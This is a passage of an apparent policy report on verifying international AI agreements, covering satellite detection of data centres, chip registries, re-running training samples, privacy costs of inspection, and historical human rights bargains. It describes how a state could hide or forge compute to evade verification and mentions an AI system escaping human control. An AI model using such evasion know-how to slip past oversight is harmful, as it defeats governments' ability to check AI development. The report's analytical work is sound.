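| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one small test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, and the four it missed were all smaller. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from that single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Finding a data centre from satellite images doesn't require anyone to read an email or identify a user.

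### Finding the chips

Governments can already look for data centres by satellite without a rival's permission. Electricity records can help too, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines, and the records belong to utilities that a cheating government could pressure. The government could also put the chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is trying to hide them.

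A chip registry, like the ledger that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss, would track each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. Besides ASML, the supply chain depends on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and on three companies that make the special memory AI chips need. Inspectors at a small number of plants could log every new chip and later visit a random sample at their declared addresses.

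No international registry exists yet. The nearest equivalent is an American agency's checks on exported chips. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says that a small budget and outdated technology hamper the agency.

Even a perfect registry of new chips would leave out the ones already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for about 30 training runs like the one in the example, although one owner is unlikely to have them all.

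### Checking what the chips are doing

Site inspection is the most familiar method. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and seals, and confirm that idle machines are switched off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now. But a rack of chips training a banned model looks the same as a rack running a chatbot for customers, so inspectors also need some evidence of what the chips are computing.

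On-chip reporting would get that evidence from the chip. Secure boot stops a chip from running unapproved control software. The approved software could then sign a record of each job, stating which code and data produced which model. Many chips have some version of this, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined government. In 2024 alone, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related security features. Designers can't fix some flaws once a chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

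Separate devices would avoid some of these problems. Network taps could copy a sample of the data passing between machines, and meters could record how much power the chips use. Owners could fit some of these to existing data centres, and engineers could keep them simple enough for both sides to examine. But inspectors might need one device per chip to get precise results, and researchers are still developing the methods for interpreting the readings.

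Re-running samples would test whether a developer has described a training job honestly. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer declares the code and data, and saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training.
2. Inspectors choose some intervals at random.
3. On computers that both sides trust, they start from one saved copy and repeat the declared training up to the next.
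4. They compare their result with the copy that the developer saved.

If a developer has misreported 5% of a 90-day run, inspectors who re-run 60 randomly chosen hours have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of catching at least one false hour. Those 60 hours are less than 3% of the run, but repeating them would still take about 1.9 million chip-hours, which would keep a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips busy for about 80 days. Checking shorter intervals would take less computation, but the developer would have to save the model more often.

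Repeated runs rarely match exactly, so inspectors have to allow small differences, and a clever developer might forge saved copies that fall within the allowed margin. Inspectors also can't detect an undeclared job by re-running a declared one that used the same chips. To find one, they would compare the power readings with the declared work. If a site has 40,000 chips and the declared run accounts for only 32,000, they can ask what the other 8,000 were doing.

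Whistleblowers can help check compliance without any new technology. Building a frontier model takes a lot of people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A treaty could give these workers a confidential way to report violations, along with rewards and protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. However, people have to be free to speak and safe afterwards. A country that imprisons its critics will produce fewer whistleblowers, so if none come forward, its rivals will have less reason to believe it is complying.

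### Why a threshold does not last

The example assumes that a dangerous model will always need 10^26 operations. According to an estimate cited by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. On the same chips, over the same 90 days, the example would change like this:

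| Years after signing | Operations needed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |

After two years, the site is too small for satellites to pick out reliably. Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but inspectors would then be looking for buildings that resemble hospitals and hotels.

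A developer can also shrink the site without any new algorithm. Spreading the training run over a year takes fewer than 8,000 chips and about 11 megawatts. If the original 32,000 chips are split between ten sites, each site needs 4.5 megawatts. Training across distant sites is slower and harder, but the methods are improving.

A cap on training does not stop anyone from running models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Developers have published many of these, and nobody can recall them. Some models also give better answers when they work on a question for longer. If an existing model can do AI research, a secret project may need only some chips and very few people, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers.

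### Which methods intrude most on people?

The methods differ enormously in how many people they expose to scrutiny. This ranking runs from the least intrusive to the most.

| Method | Who comes under scrutiny | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images; counting chips at factories | Companies, and hardly any individuals | Satellites in use; factory counts feasible but need an agreement |
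| Whistleblower channels | People who choose to report, and those they accuse | In use in other fields |
| Power meters and network taps in large data centres | Operators, and possibly their customers | Basic devices exist; reliable analysis is research |
| Site inspection | Data-centre staff | In use in other fields |
| On-chip reporting; re-running training samples | People whose personal data is in the training material | Mostly research |
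| Interviews; access to staff messages | Thousands of employees | Feasible now |
| Tracking researchers; reviewing papers before publication | Tens of thousands of researchers, and their readers | Feasible now |
| Inspecting prompts | Everyone who uses the service | Companies do it; proof for a foreign inspector is research |

The order is partly a matter of judgement. For example, a network tap that records only how much data moves is harmless to customers, but one that copies their conversations belongs at the bottom.

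Unfortunately, several of the intrusive methods are ready before several of the gentler ones. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside AI companies and could read internal communications. The article is probably right that this could begin long before secure chips are available. Governments negotiating in a hurry after an accident would therefore be tempted to start by reading employees' messages, and might not stop when less intrusive tools became available. An expiry date for each intrusive power would reduce that risk.

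Inspecting prompts is intrusive even when a computer does the reading. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day, of which 1,000 are really about making weapons. A filter that catches all 1,000 but also flags one in every thousand innocent conversations would give investigators about a million false alarms a day, or roughly a thousand for every real case. Many would come from students, novelists and nurses. AI companies already run such filters on their own services, but the worst a company can usually do is close an account, whereas a government can arrest someone.

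### The draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a strict agreement shows how limits on machines can end up restricting people too. It is a November 2025 draft by Scher, Abecassis and two co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto decisions.

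The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. On the assumptions used earlier, such a run needs about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, so satellites would be no use. The draft therefore requires every cluster larger than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, American and Chinese inspectors would examine the code and data and approve the job in writing before it began.

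Other proposals are much less strict. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, two of them set the ban at 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher.

The draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, more efficient AI chips, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. An international technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban. Governments could not fund, teach or publish banned research. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, place auditors in organisations, and monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who used to work in restricted fields. Each country would set its own penalties. The commentary on the draft cites a possible model for severe ones, a 1946 American law on atomic secrets that allowed the death penalty for treasonous disclosure.

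These provisions fare poorly on the three-part test for limiting rights. The rule must be clear, but the ban depends on whether work would "materially advance" superintelligence, and the head of the technical body could change the boundary immediately for up to 30 days. Monitoring people's whereabouts because they once did lawful research is hard to defend as proportionate, especially if it continues for decades. The draft allows researchers to request changes to the categories, but only governments can use its dispute procedure. The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which binds China, also protects the freedom needed for scientific research. In the United States, it is unclear whether a ban on publishing would survive in court. The government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could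 rule.

Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research, but they believe that a limit on training would fail without it. If algorithms keep improving, inspectors will have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including the ones in people's homes. A single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed to about a seventh. On this view, restricting several thousand specialists protects everyone else from much wider surveillance. The draft exempts work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the restrictions.

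This argument is right that a cap on computing power alone is weak, but its own follow-up work suggests that the research ban would be very hard to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check it, including employee-monitoring software, lie detectors and sting operations. The paper cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new techniques used in two leading models. No known method could find all the clusters of that size, so inspectors would have to watch people instead.

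Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his methods for political repression, and he regards whistleblowing as one of the least invasive. He also guesses that a credibly enforced ban on the research would by itself cut research effort to between 1 and 10% of its previous level. That weakens the case for tracking researchers, since a published law, protected whistleblowers and searches approved by a judge might achieve most of what tracking would. Whether the remaining research matters depends on how close someone already is to superintelligence, which nobody knows.

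Governments could also accept that a cap on training will be temporary. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread, rather than to prevent them for ever. A few years' delay is not enough for anyone who thinks superintelligence would kill everybody, but it could give governments time to repair software against hacking and stock vaccines against engineered diseases.

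### Can inspectors get an answer without seeing the secrets?

Privacy-preserving verification lets an inspector check whether a claim is true while learning as little as possible about anything else. One version uses a shared computer room. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers so it can trust the result. The inspected side brings its model and data, guards the doors and cables, and allows only a short, agreed answer to leave, such as "pass" or "fail".

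Re-running training samples in such a room could in principle reveal only the answer, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) identifies practical security problems.

In another version, confidential computing, both sides encrypt their information, agree on a program, and rely on the chip to run only that program. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted the technique with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that current versions can't yet cover the hundreds or thousands of chips in a frontier training run.

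Rivals would have good reason to distrust each other's chips. Chinese officials could fear that a chip designed in California contains a hidden way to copy secrets or switch the chip off. American officials could fear that a Chinese chip reports whatever Beijing wants. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple devices with published designs, which both sides would help develop and take apart at random. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) goes further by trying to do without a processor that both sides trust. It proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world.

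Arms control offers some encouraging precedents. The sensor that checked Soviet missiles without revealing their design solved a similar problem, and in 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out verification methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites that experiment and concludes that verification is one of the safer subjects for rivals to research together. If American and Chinese engineers had both tried and failed to break a verification device, they would have better reason to trust it than if they had only its maker's assurance.

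These techniques mainly protect the secrets of companies and governments. They protect users only if the agreed program avoids personal information. A sealed computer could keep a company's model secret and still read every user's conversations and pass the suspicious ones to the police.

### What governments could check with little intrusion

Governments could check limits on very large training runs with little effect on private life, at least for the first year or two. A limit around 10^26 operations would involve a modest number of companies and buildings that satellites can already see. Governments could also count new chips at the factory. Satellite monitoring and chip counts would both need support from site inspections and whistleblowers, and both would sometimes miss a well-hidden site.

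Rules on releasing models can be checked with fairly little intrusion on privacy if they apply to developers and not users. An inspector could confirm that a company had tested whether a model would help with biological weapons, and that the public version was the same model, without seeing any customer's conversations. These checks would not stop someone from secretly passing the model to an ally or misusing it later.

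Governments can't thoroughly check limits on what individuals ask AI to do, or on research that needs only a few chips, without watching large numbers of people. Safeguards against terrorism, which rivals should find easiest to agree on, therefore need careful design. Governments could require companies to test their models and make them refuse dangerous requests, and require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, without collecting everyone's prompts.

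Military promises are hard to check for a different reason. Checking whether a human approved a strike would hardly affect the privacy of ordinary citizens, but it would show a rival how an army makes its decisions. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years and that rules on AI weapons will be much harder to verify.

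## Do human rights provisions help or sink agreements between rivals?

Careful inspection methods can keep an AI agreement from harming people's rights. Negotiators would still have to decide whether to write rights into the agreement, and people disagree about whether doing so would help or sink it.

One view is that human rights demands make rivals abandon talks. Leaders who came to discuss weapons or trade may see foreign judgment of how they treat their own citizens as an attempt to weaken their hold on power. Another view is that rights provisions make agreements more legitimate and longer-lasting. Voters and legislatures in freer countries are more willing to support a deal that protects people, and a government that has to answer to courts and journalists finds it harder to cheat in secret.

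Both views could be right, because the first is mostly about whether rivals sign an agreement and the second is mostly about what happens afterwards. In the 1970s the Soviet Union faced rights demands in two sets of negotiations with the West, and it rejected one agreement and signed the other.

### Trade for emigration

In August 1972 the Soviet government began charging educated citizens who wanted to emigrate for the cost of their education. *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj, 2005) puts the highest fees at the equivalent of several tens of thousands of dollars. The fees fell mainly on Jews who hoped to move to Israel or the United States. Two months later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement. Under it, the Soviet Union would repay $722 million of its wartime debt, and President Nixon would ask Congress to grant Soviet goods most-favoured-nation status, meaning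 the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries.

An amendment by Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik withheld most-favored-nation trade status and government-backed credit from communist countries that stopped their citizens from leaving or charged them more than a nominal fee to leave. Moscow stopped charging emigrants for their education before Congress passed the amendment. Pregelj dates this change to late 1972, while *Jackson-Vanik*, a history by Korey, who campaigned for the amendment, dates it to March 1973.

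In 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, who opposed the amendment, negotiated with both the senators and the Soviet government. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, suggested 45,000 Jewish emigrants a year, and the senators suggested 75,000. Jackson announced a compromise figure of 60,000 on 18 October. Eight days later Gromyko handed Kissinger a letter denying that Moscow had given any such assurance, and Kissinger did not tell the Senate about it. The Soviet news agency published the letter on 18 December and accused Congress of interfering in Soviet internal affairs. President Ford signed the amendment into law on 3 January 1975, and later that month the Soviet Union cancelled the trade agreement.

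Either the rights demand or a limit on credit could have driven the Soviet Union away. Congress had passed a separate law limiting American government credit for the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years, when Moscow wanted more than $1 billion over three. Korey thinks the credit limit caused the break, as did more than 100 Soviet Jews whose letter appears in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S*.

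Korey and the letter's signatories supported the amendment, so they had a reason to blame something other than it. The timing partly supports their account. Moscow complained only in private for two months, then went public when the Senate was about to give final approval to the credit limit. But Gromyko wrote his letter well before that vote, so the publicly announced figure had probably angered him too.

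The emigration figures, from Korey and from JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, don't settle the argument either.

| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union | Relations with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13,000 | Before the main détente agreements |
| 1973 | Almost 35,000 | Détente; Congress debates the amendment |
| 1975 | 13,221 | Amendment in force; trade agreement cancelled |
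| 1979 | 51,320 | Moscow wants the Senate to approve SALT II |
| 1984 | 896 | After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1986 | 914 | Gorbachev's second year |
| 1990 | 213,000 | The Cold War is ending |

Emigration fell by more than half between 1973 and 1975. But by Korey's account it had already dropped 40% in the first half of 1974, before the amendment became law, and it reached a record in 1979 with the amendment still in force. Emigration followed the general state of relations more closely than it followed the law.

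American officials may even have encouraged the low emigration figure for 1975. In *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin, 'Record of a Conversation'* (1975), the Soviet ambassador in Washington writes that Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller advised Moscow, at a lunch on 15 January, not to increase emigration for the time being because an increase would encourage the opponents of détente in Congress. In a later speech reported by JTA, Kissinger complained that Congress had "sharply reduced Soviet emigration". The record of the lunch is one diplomat's account, and Moscow might have kept the numbers down anyway.

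Dobrynin's record is also evidence that the rights condition, which helped to sink the trade agreement it was attached to, did little damage elsewhere. The arms talks continued, and the three men went on to discuss a treaty on strategic weapons and a visit by Brezhnev, who had sent a message urging progress in every other area.

The condition did produce results elsewhere, and eventually in Moscow. Hungary gave written assurances on emigration in 1978 and got its trade agreement. In December 1990 the first President Bush suspended the restrictions on the Soviet Union, and the White House (1990) offered it up to $1 billion in credit guarantees to buy food. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had opened the borders, partly for reasons of his own, and the Soviet economy was in serious trouble.

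### Borders for promises

Seven months after signing the trade law, Ford joined Brezhnev and the leaders of 33 other states in Helsinki to sign the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. The Soviet Union had wanted such a conference since the 1950s to confirm the borders left by the Second World War, including the one that divided Germany. Western European governments wanted the agreement to benefit people living in the Soviet bloc.

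The Final Act gave each side part of what it wanted. The signatories declared Europe's frontiers "inviolable", though states could still change them peacefully and by agreement, and the United States still refused to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. In return for the declaration on frontiers, the communist governments promised to respect human rights, including freedom of thought and religion, and to make it easier for families to reunite and for people and information to cross borders. Another principle ruled out intervention in internal affairs, and Soviet officials planned to use it against anyone who complained about human rights.

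The Final Act was not a treaty and carried no penalties, but every government had to publish it and agreed to meet again to review how well they were keeping it. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed the full text, so Soviet citizens could read what their leaders had promised.

Some citizens of the Soviet bloc began to check whether their governments were keeping the human rights promises they had made in the Helsinki Accords. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected evidence of abuses and sent it to the governments that had signed. The group produced nearly 200 reports. Similar groups soon formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia, and in January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents published Charter 77, which called on their government to keep the same promises.

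The Soviet government crushed these groups, and for a decade the Final Act made life more dangerous for the people who acted on it. Police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. By September 1982 only three members of the Moscow group were still free and active, and they announced that it was closing. Anatoly Marchenko, one of the group's founders, died in prison in December 1986.

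The political scientist Daniel Thomas nevertheless argues, in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), that the Helsinki Final Act helped bring down communist rule. Communist leaders wanted the respectability of a European agreement, so they accepted rules they did not mean to follow. Dissidents used those rules to organise and to reach Western politicians, who then raised individual cases at every review meeting. By the mid-1980s a Soviet leader who wanted better relations with the West had to do something about human rights. In Thomas's account, Gorbachev's concessions gave opposition movements the room to challenge the party's monopoly on power.

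Other scholars give more weight to money and power. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth attribute the Soviet retreat mainly to a failing economy that could no longer support a superpower's commitments. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues in *Uncivil Society* (2009) that, outside Poland, organised opposition was tiny and the communist establishments caused their own collapse. Poland's Solidarity movement had millions of members, but it grew out of strikes over prices, pay and the right to form a free union.

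The timing supports the sceptics on the main point, because repression got worse for ten years after Helsinki and eased only under Gorbachev, who needed to cut military spending whatever the dissidents said. Thomas is more convincing about the form the change took. Without the review meetings, Western governments would have had less reason to keep asking about particular prisoners, and Gorbachev might have found easier ways to show goodwill.

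The Final Act shows that rivals can sign an agreement with rights provisions and stay in it. Moscow never withdrew, even when Western diplomats read out the names of its prisoners at the meetings. This supports the second view less than it seems to, because an agreement without penalties is easy to stay in. Russia still belongs to the organisation that grew out of the conference, even though it broke the promise on borders by invading Ukraine.

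The two bargains differed in what Moscow got and in who would judge its behaviour. At Helsinki, Moscow got most of what it wanted on borders in exchange for general promises that it expected to interpret for itself. In the trade dispute, it faced a public target and a foreign legislature that could cut off the benefits, which later shrank.

### Rights in UN resolutions on AI

Governments have readily included human rights in non-binding statements about AI. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution affirms that people have the same rights online as offline, including throughout the life of an AI system. It also calls on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution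 on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, again by consensus and with American support. It also refers to human rights but is mostly about development.

Human rights wording did not stop either power from supporting the other's resolution. But General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and these two cover only non-military AI. That December, Russia and North Korea voted against the Assembly's resolution on military AI.

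### What the security exemptions leave out

The first legally binding international treaty on AI is a framework convention on AI and human rights, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Its parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, assess the risks before and after a system goes into use, and consider whether to ban some uses. People whose rights a system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions and complain to an authority.

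These duties apply directly to public authorities and their contractors. For other private companies, a government can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these activities are still expected to comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence.

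Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". SecurityWeek quotes a broader complaint from Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, that the convention's principles and obligations are "overbroad and fraught with caveats". "Blanket" is slightly too strong for national security, because a government that spies on its citizens with AI must still follow its older human rights treaties. But it is exempt from the new duties to keep records, share information and hear complaints, which would help someone discover that a secret system had harmed them.

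A human rights treaty can apply to national security work without banning it. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 lets governments interfere with privacy for national security, but only as far as is necessary in a democratic society, and judges can check whether they have gone further. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy because it lacked adequate safeguards, but the court did not forbid bulk interception itself. The drafters of the AI convention could have followed this model, but fewer countries might have signed.

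The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so all three member ratifications are still missing. Neither China nor Russia has signed.

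The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company operates them. If the police start to use such a system for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies. Risse points to criticism of the act for allowing biometric surveillance under broadly defined national security exceptions. The EU is the only party to have ratified the AI convention, and the draft decision on joining it, which EU Monitor reproduces, told the European Commission to avoid discussing national security at meetings of the parties.

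These exemptions make it easier for governments to sign, which suggests that rights provisions seldom sink an agreement if security services can ignore them. But a deal between Washington and Beijing on AI security would be almost entirely about the activities that the exemptions cover, so if negotiators copied the usual exemption into it, the rights provisions would apply to very little.

### A treaty that human rights groups opposed

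The UN Convention against Cybercrime has rights clauses and no general security exemption, yet many human rights groups campaigned against it. They worried mainly about how police would use it.

Suppose a government punishes insulting the president with five years in prison. That is long enough to count as a serious crime under the convention, so its police can ask another country for a suspect's messages. The other country may refuse if the act is not a crime there or if it suspects political persecution, but it is not required to refuse. It may also keep the request secret, which leaves the suspect unable to challenge it. The groups warned that governments could use these powers against journalists, gay people and political opponents. Technology companies added that vague definitions of hacking could put security researchers at risk.

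The final negotiations in August 2024 were an unusually direct test of whether rights clauses drive governments away. Iran requested a vote on deleting a paragraph under which nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights. The proposal lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Russia voted with Iran, but neither country then blocked the convention. The governments that disliked the clause accepted it because they wanted the rest of the convention.

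They may have calculated, as Brezhnev did, that they could tolerate it. The convention has no court, and its safeguards depend mostly on national law. The EU and about 70 states, including China and Russia, signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign at the ceremony. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

An AI agreement would raise the same problem if it required countries to share evidence about people who misuse models. A clause affirming human rights would protect suspects much less than a rule requiring countries to refuse requests for evidence about speech or political activity.

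### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration at the end of their summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. In its four points, the leaders committed to UN reform, said they planned to produce more refined fuel, repeated the nuclear powers' 2022 statement that nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no limits on arms, and Putin conceded afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt report.

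The leaders also called state consent and the immunity of state officials "of paramount importance", and warned the International Criminal Court (ICC) and similar bodies against abusing their jurisdiction. Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that China, Russia and the United States have all stayed out of the ICC. But the court can try people from countries that never joined if the crime took place in a country that accepts its jurisdiction. It issued a warrant for Putin in March 2023 over the unlawful removal of Ukrainian children. Trump has his own dispute with the court, which is seeking the arrest of the former Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani (2026), in *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin*, describe opposition to the court as common ground between Trump and Putin.

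The declaration does not mention AI or human rights. *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Putin offered to cooperate on AI governance during the meeting, and that Xi asked the others to respect each country's social system and stay out of its internal affairs. The point about courts could still affect AI. If an official ordered an unlawful attack with an autonomous weapon, an international court might offer the victims' families their only chance of a trial, and all three governments have now objected in advance to a prosecution without their consent.

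Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, called the pushback against courts the most interesting part of the declaration. It raises a possibility that neither of the two views allows for, which is that rivals may easily agree on rights when the agreement reduces scrutiny of themselves. Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev's joint statement from their 1987 Washington meeting at least recorded that they had discussed human rights.

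### Three ways to include rights

Negotiators who want an AI agreement to protect people have three main designs to choose from.

| | Rights as a condition | Rights in a parallel track | Rights built into enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What a government must do** | Change how it treats its people | Discuss rights in separate talks | Obey limits on how anyone checks or enforces the agreement |
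| **Example** | Jackson–Vanik amendment, 1974 | Washington summit, 1987 | EU–US agreement on bank data, 2010 |
| **If it fails to** | It loses the benefits | Nothing automatic | The other side can refuse data or access |
| **Main weakness** | One dispute can end the whole deal | Leaders can drop the subject | Abuses outside the agreement continue |

**Rights as a condition** is the only design that directly pressures a government to change its behaviour at home. It works best if the other government badly wants the benefit and can give way without admitting it, as Moscow did when it quietly dropped the education fee. It is least suited to an agreement that both sides need for their safety. Washington could refuse to sell China chips until Beijing stopped using AI to monitor the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in Xinjiang. But it could hardly set the same condition for discussing an AI system that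 had escaped human control, because refusing to talk would endanger Americans too.

In his second term, Reagan pursued **human rights in parallel** with arms control. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles that he signed with Gorbachev in December 1987 had no rights clause, but he promised to put human rights, including emigration, high on the summit's agenda. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency counted 7,250 Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union that year before the summit, compared with 914 in all of 1986. Improving relations probably produced both the treaty and the departures, so the figures don't prove that Reagan's approach worked. The EU has held a human rights dialogue with China since 1995, and human rights groups complain that it has achieved very little. Separate talks seem to help mainly when the other government already wants to change its reputation.

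**Rights protections built into enforcement** require less of governments, because they restrict only how the agreement is enforced, not how a government treats its people in general. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury searched records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, to trace money going to terrorists. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected a deal to continue this, mainly over privacy. Five months later it approved a new version, under which Europol, the EU's police agency, had to approve each American request, searches had to concern terrorism, and an EU official in Washington could block them. The demand for privacy protections delayed the agreement by a few months and improved it.

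Even so, Europol's own data protection supervisors found in 2011 that the American requests were too vague to check properly. The United States and the EU are also allies, so Washington had less reason than a rival would to suspect that the Parliament's objections were a trap.

An AI agreement could protect rights by letting inspectors count chips and measure power use but barring them from reading customers' conversations. It could also require investigators to get a judge's approval before identifying a user, and bar governments from using what they learn to prosecute speech. Beijing would have reason to accept some of these limits even if it didn't share other countries' views of rights, because rules that keep American inspectors away from personal data would also keep them away from Chinese secrets. It would be much less likely to accept an independent body to hear complaints from Chinese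 citizens, since the Communist Party does not let courts overrule it on security.

Negotiators can combine the designs. The missile treaty's inspection rules protected secrets, while Reagan raised emigration in separate talks. Helsinki came closest to a parallel track, although its promises on rights and borders were in the same document. Governments had to publish the text and meet again, so private citizens could use it in ways Brezhnev had not planned for.

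### Would a quiet deal legitimise repression?

The usual case for leaving rights out of agreements is that governments concede more in private. Nixon made this argument about Soviet emigration, but dissidents often disagreed. In 1973 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to Congress in support of the Jackson–Vanik amendment, calling its rejection a betrayal of those who wanted to leave and of political prisoners in camps and mental hospitals. He also argued on security grounds that a minimal right to emigrate was necessary for "mutual trust" between the two countries.

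A deal on AI could legitimise repression. A summit gives a leader prestige, and Eyal thought that Putin left Shenzhen with more credibility. Foreign governments may also stop criticising a partner whose cooperation they need. Worst of all, they could give that partner new tools. According to Risse, the authorities in Xinjiang already feed data from cameras, phone software and police databases into systems that mark people for detention. If an agreement on terrorist misuse of AI required every country to identify suspicious users, China could cite it to justify monitoring more people.

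Defenders of quiet deals reply that preventing a catastrophe also protects rights. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war started by mistake would kill political prisoners too, and governments tend to suspend freedoms in an emergency. This argument has some support in international law. The committee that oversees the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights said in 2018 that the right to life obliges states to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

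The reply is strong when an agreement only restrains governments. A promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons gives the police no new power, and it would be perverse to refuse it because the other party jails dissidents. Reagan signed the missile treaty while Soviet camps still held political prisoners. The reply is much weaker for measures that act on the public, because a government can describe almost any surveillance as protection against disaster. A government proposing such a measure should have to show that it would reduce the danger and that a check on machines or companies would not work as well.

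## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI?

The closest precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China is a promise about hacking. American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers, some of them soldiers, were stealing designs and business plans to help Chinese competitors. On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he and Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage.

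The promise did not cover ordinary spying, such as the theft of personnel records on more than 21 million people from the US government, which American officials blamed on China. It was a joint statement, not a treaty, and had no inspectors. Each government published its own list of results, and the two lists gave the central promise in almost the same words. Officials also agreed to some confidence-building measures: answering each other's requests for help with investigations, holding ministerial meetings twice a year, and setting up a hotline for requests that got stuck.

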